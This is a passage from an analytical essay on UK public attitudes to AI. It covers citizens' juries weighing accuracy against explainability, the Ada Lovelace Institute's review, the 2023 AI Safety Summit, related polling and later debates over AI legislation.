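The second paper, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), reports on two British citizens' juries held in February 2019. Each had 18 members and met for five days, one in Manchester and the other in Coventry. The jurors broadly matched the population of England in age, gender and other characteristics. After hearing from expert witnesses, they chose between three imaginary systems in each of four situations. One system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, another matched the expert's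 accuracy and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

| Situation | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Screening job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
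| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Jurors thought accuracy in health care would save lives and prevent the waste of donated kidneys. One compared a transplant to a lottery win, where people need to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. Accuracy seemed less important to them in recruitment, because there might not be a single best candidate and feedback could help rejected applicants improve. The criminal justice decision depended on whether someone might reoffend, and jurors doubted that AI could judge this. They also worried about biased data.

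The witnesses may have influenced the jurors' votes. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts rather than job applicants or suspects. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that people don't always have to choose between accuracy and explainability, because a simple system that they can understand may be just as accurate as a complex one.

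Even so, the votes do not support a general preference for explanations. The juries put explainability ahead of accuracy in the vote on criminal justice but did the reverse in the votes on health. The first Ada–Turing report nevertheless cites this paper as evidence that citizens' juries put explainability first.

The review later qualifies its main claim by saying that people's choice between accuracy and explanation depends on the context. This comes from workshops by Woodruff and colleagues, whose participants considered whether a decision was mechanical or a matter of judgement, how serious the consequences were, whether the person affected would get another chance, and whether they could act on an explanation. The choice also depended on whose side participants took. For job screening, they thought that an applicant might want an explanation while the employer might prefer accuracy.

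In the workshops, serious consequences alone did not determine whether people preferred accuracy or transparency. People wanted accuracy for a stroke, but some wanted transparency when a mistake could send someone to prison. A few preferred a less accurate system for law enforcement or other decisions because they thought its results would be easier to challenge. The juries showed a similar split between health care and criminal justice, which suggests that the high-stakes effect in Nussberger and colleagues' American studies does not apply to every kind of decision.

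Woodruff and colleagues conclude that sacrificing other qualities for an explanation is "not always the right choice". Six of the eleven authors worked at Google, which might find it expensive to have to explain every AI decision. But the jury researchers, whose funders included the Information Commissioner's Office, also argued for different rules in different fields instead of a universal rule.

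The review's broader claim that explanations matter to the public therefore holds up well. Its stronger claim, that they matter even at the expense of accuracy, is true for some decisions, particularly in criminal justice, but not in general. Field Reid and colleagues' qualification fits the evidence better than the sentence it qualifies, but they should also have mentioned that Nussberger and colleagues found an overall preference for accuracy.

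Newer research also finds that people prioritise accuracy when AI is used in health care. The Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combines nationally representative polling with a deliberative exercise across the UK. Ipsos, which carried out the research, reports in *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* that people see significant potential benefits but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. The juries weighed accuracy against explanation rather than speed, so this research doesn't repeat their test, but it suggests that people who want AI in health care to be accurate also want someone to check that it is.

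## What did the review ask of policymakers, and how was it used?

Field Reid and colleagues made two main requests of policymakers. The first was to use research on public attitudes to strengthen regulation and independent oversight of AI, with risk assessments before anyone deploys a system and redress when it goes wrong. The second was to let the public take part in decisions through processes that could change the outcome. There is little sign that UK policymakers acted on the review itself, and in December 2025 the government rejected the idea of a general AI law.

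The review's requests were broad, and its conclusions name no bill, regulator, budget or deadline. A minister could agree with the whole review without having to do anything specific, which makes its influence hard to trace. The institute had already argued for regulation and participation in its policy papers earlier that year, and the review mainly added evidence to that case.

### From consultation to shared power

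Field Reid and colleagues use a scale that ranks ways of engaging the public by how much power they give people. The scale comes from the International Association for Public Participation, a professional body. In consultation, officials ask for people's views and then decide alone. In involvement and collaboration, the next two levels, people work with officials to develop a policy. In empowerment, the top level, the public make the decision.

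The authors class surveys, interviews and focus groups as consultation. By that measure, 20 of the 30 studies they reviewed only consulted people. Citizens' juries, assemblies and co-designed research can reach any of the higher levels of participation, depending on what happens to the results. If officials ignore a jury's recommendations, its members have had no more power than survey respondents, however well the organisers ran the jury.

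This is why the review warns against "tick-box" participation, in which officials invite the public to approve a decision they have largely made already. The institute's earlier report *Rethinking data* called this "participation washing". Field Reid and colleagues argue that the practice makes decisions less legitimate and effective, and that people who feel ignored may stop trusting the process. They recommend involving people early, and cite climate policy pilots whose organisers found this worked better than asking for comments on a draft.

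Two of the review's examples show how much a citizens' assembly's influence depends on its link to a real decision. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional restrictions on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year. The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, held in 2021, had no comparable route to a decision. Field Reid and colleagues suggest it as a precedent for a global assembly on AI, but they also quote an independent evaluation which found that the assembly had exposed how hard it is to influence global climate governance. They accept that not all their examples succeeded, and say that governments' lack of commitment to citizens' recommendations is one reason such processes can fail.

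The case for participation in "What do the public think about AI?" is stronger on legitimacy than on results. People affected by a decision have a claim to be heard whether or not hearing them improves it. The review also says that participation will improve outcomes for people affected by technology, but it relies mostly on experience in other fields and acknowledges that governments have rarely used these methods for AI. In 2023, therefore, there was little evidence on whether citizens' assemblies would lead to better AI rules.

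Ministers of both main parties have been more willing to consult the public than to share power with them. *Citizens' Assemblies* (2024), on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, gives the Labour government's position. Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, wrote that assemblies could usefully complement representative democracy but were not intended to replace it. That position is compatible with an assembly that advises parliament, as Ireland's did, but not with one that has the final say.

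### The week of the summit

On 26 October 2023, the day the institute published the review, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech about AI at the Royal Society (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He warned that AI could help terrorists and make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity might lose control of it. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, because the companies that built them should not be left "marking their own homework".

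Sunak said the UK would not "rush to regulate", because the government preferred to encourage innovation and because it was hard to write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. Like many people in the review's studies, he thought companies need outside scrutiny, but he proposed government testing instead of new law. He did not mention involving the public in these decisions. He also named catching benefit fraudsters as one use of AI in government, but did not discuss what would happen to people whom a system wrongly accused.

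The same day, Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, gave a written answer to Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, who had asked what plans the government had to encourage public participation in questions about AI, and what role citizens' assemblies might play. Camrose listed what the government had done. An open survey for its 2021 AI strategy had received over 400 responses, and over 400 individuals and organisations had contributed to a consultation on its 2023 white paper. Before the summit there had been four official events with outside bodies, and question-and-answer sessions on X. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation ran an annual survey, focus groups and deliberative dialogues.

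Most of this was consultation in the review's sense. The dialogues could have gone beyond consultation, but Camrose said only that people across government, universities and business used the centre's findings. He did not name a decision that the findings had changed, and he did not answer the question about citizens' assemblies.

The UK Government's summary of its summit preparations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes a "truly inclusive public dialogue". There were 24 events, with partners including the Royal Society, the trade body techUK and the Founders Forum, a network of entrepreneurs. Ministers attended most of them and met people from business, charities, research and the media. Members of the public could take part in the online sessions, but the summary describes no attempt to recruit a cross-section of the population, as a citizens' jury would.

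Some people at the events also wanted more public involvement. They told the government that hearing public views was important and suggested that engaging citizens would help it understand how AI affects society. Others wanted the government to publicise the benefits of AI, because public fears were slowing its adoption. That is close to the "building trust" approach that the institute criticises.

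The summit had a limited guest list and a narrow subject. In another written answer of 26 October, Paul Scully, a technology minister, said that it would focus on risks from the most powerful systems and that civil society representatives would attend. The AI Fringe, a separate series of events that week, gave more people a chance to discuss AI but was not part of the official talks. The institute thought the preparations had not involved civil society and the public enough, and later gave this as its reason for publishing the review.

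### A poll about different dangers

The government did ask members of the public some questions about AI safety. The polling company Deltapoll ran the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It interviewed over 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries, including 1,090 in the UK, between 9 and 13 October, and weighted the results to match each country's adult population.

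In the UK, 76% of respondents agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe, the joint highest figure with Singapore. The lowest was 59%, in Japan. 62% of UK respondents favoured a government-backed institute to evaluate powerful AI. The interviews ended 13 days before Sunak announced such an institute, and the government published the results the day after his speech. The poll certainly helped ministers to present the policy, but its timing doesn't show whether it also helped to shape it.

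Deltapoll asked about dangers that hardly feature in the review. In nearly all the countries, more than half of respondents were worried about AI being used for cyberattacks, AI helping to design biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI. Deltapoll also asked whether they agreed with a statement Sunak quoted in his speech, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country.

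The review is mainly about everyday uses of AI. Field Reid and colleagues suggest that a focus on matters such as national security may not reflect the public's main concerns. However, the Deltapoll results show that many people worry about extreme risks when a pollster names them, but participants in the focus groups on foundation models did not raise extinction unprompted. These findings are compatible, because a danger can worry people without being the first one they think of. A survey would have to ask people to choose between extreme and everyday risks to find out which they want the government to tackle first.

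The poll and the review agree on some points. Respondents across the nine countries thought AI was most useful for detecting crime from surveillance footage and diagnosing illness, and police facial recognition and cancer scans were also popular in the Ada–Turing survey. Support for independent testing is also consistent with the wish for independent oversight. But testing is only part of what the Citizens' Biometrics Council meant by regulation with "teeth". A testing institute that finds a system dangerous still needs legal powers, or the developer's cooperation, to keep it off the market.

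### Who used the review?

On its web page *Public Participation & Research*, the Ada Lovelace Institute says the review helped to strengthen the institute's case for regulation and drew attention to the need for public engagement. It does not claim that the review changed a law or a government decision.

The institute makes larger claims for two of the studies that the review cites. Researchers presented the first Ada–Turing survey to a group of MPs and peers interested in AI. The institute also says that evidence from the Citizens' Biometrics Council influenced a UK data protection bill and the European Union's AI Act, but it doesn't name the clauses affected. The review came out after the survey's publication and the Council's work, so it shouldn't be credited with any influence they had.

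When the review appeared, the trade publication Research Live reported it alongside Sunak's announcement and quoted Colom's complaint that decision-makers frequently overlook public voices. Another trade publication, UKAuthority, ran the misleading headline *Review conveys that public is neutral on AI*. Its article described the public's views as nuanced, and a person can welcome AI in cancer diagnosis and object to it in recruitment without being neutral about either.

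Direct citations in policy documents are much harder to find. Seven weeks after the review came out, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs MPs and peers on research, published Gajjar's *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* (2023). Gajjar summarised public attitudes using the Ada–Turing survey, the government's tracker survey and public dialogues reported by the Royal Society. The review is not among the briefing's 169 references, even though two members of the institute's staff commented on a draft. Gajjar may still have valued the review, since writers who need a figure usually cite the survey that produced it.

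Later references follow the same pattern. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records Holmes telling the House of Lords in November 2025 that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if it were "specifically regulated". He used the figure, from the second Ada–Turing survey, to argue for a bill covering the whole economy, but the survey asked about laws and regulations in general, not about a single new act.

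The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants the UK to adopt AI faster, has used the same research for a different purpose. *What the UK Thinks About AI* cites survey work by the government, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, notes that people are more comfortable with AI when there are safeguards, and concludes that political leaders can do much to "bring the public on board". The Ada Lovelace Institute treats the public's conditions for accepting AI as a reason to regulate, whereas the Tony Blair Institute presents meeting them mainly as a way to increase adoption. The two aims can lead to some of the same safeguards, but they conflict if the public would rather not have a particular system at all.

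The government also needed the review less than an organisation without its own researchers would. It already ran a regular tracker survey, which informed its approach to future policy, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The tide is changing* (2023). No change in UK policy can be traced to the review with any confidence, though officials may have read it without citing it, and a committee report or speech may refer to it.

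### Legislation since the summit

The approach Sunak defended dated from the March 2023 white paper. As POST explains in a briefing on AI policy, existing regulators were to apply shared principles, such as fairness and redress, using laws in areas such as data protection and equality. There were practical arguments for this besides encouraging innovation. Participants at the government's pre-summit events said that rules tied to particular technologies could quickly become outdated, and that the cost of complying with complicated rules could favour large companies over start-ups.

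The Conservative government later moved towards limited legislation. In April 2024 Camrose wrote that it had set out a case for targeted binding measures on the most powerful AI systems. Holmes wanted a wider law and introduced his own bill. According to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, it would have created an AI authority to keep regulators in different sectors aligned. *Proposed UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists public engagement among the bill's principles. Holmes complained that the government had given itself "all the eyes and not the hands to act". In the debate he cited an institute report on governments' approaches to regulation, but it does not appear to have been the review.

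The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but the general election was called before the Commons could debate it. Holmes reintroduced it in 2025, under the new Labour government.

The institute continued its campaign with newer evidence. In March 2025 it published the second Ada–Turing survey as part of Public Voices in AI, which was launched in Parliament that month. UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* quotes Field Reid criticising the government's "inaction in legislating". In June, *License to build* (Parker, 2025) set out six lessons for public services from the institute's research on attitudes. Parker argued that public bodies need the public's permission to use AI successfully, and that going beyond what people are comfortable with could make AI harder to use. This argument better suited a government that prioritised adoption, because it presented public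 support as a condition of success and not only as a matter of rights.

Michael Birtwistle, who leads the institute's work on law and policy, gave a more detailed criticism to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that October. In the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), he says that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". He says that few rules cover the development, sale or purchase of AI outside fields such as medicine, where safety law applies, and that no regulator oversees its use in recruitment or in much of the public sector, including the benefits system. He also says that existing regulators lack resources, and that a new data law has made it easier to automate decisions without people's consent.

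Birtwistle preferred the European Union's approach, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses and special rules for the most powerful models. Another witness, Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton, agreed that UK regulators lacked the necessary skills but was less sure about copying other countries. She mentioned an American academic's view that it can be good to be second, because a country that waits can see what happens elsewhere.

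The Labour government had promised a bill, but repeatedly put off consulting on it. In *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, Holmes asked the government whether the consultation would appear in September and what ministers were doing to engage the public. Birtwistle told the committee that the consultation had reportedly been delayed until 2026. He expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with recent systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had described its subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

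When Holmes called for a bill in November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that AI was already regulated. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate* (2025) also records a commitment to ensure UK laws are ready for the changes AI will bring. Lloyd and Birtwistle agreed that existing law applies to AI but disagreed about whether it covers enough. A survey of public attitudes can't settle that question, because the answer depends on what the law says and how well regulators enforce it. In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, rejected an all-encompassing AI bill.

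Even the narrower laws that both governments considered would have done little about the concerns in the review, because they were aimed at the most powerful models. People in the review's studies worried most about decisions on jobs, loans and benefits, which employers, banks and public bodies can automate with much simpler systems. Ministers could still regulate those uses one sector at a time. How well that works for anyone refused a job or a benefit depends on whether a regulator has the duty and the means to investigate.

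The government has continued to support public dialogue on AI. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), a report by the polling company Ipsos, covers a dialogue about the skills that people will need. The technology department supported the research, but the report carries a notice that its findings and recommendations do not represent government policy. Although such notices are normal for commissioned research, they leave ministers free to ignore what the participants recommended. Field Reid and colleagues wanted a firm government commitment that would prevent this.
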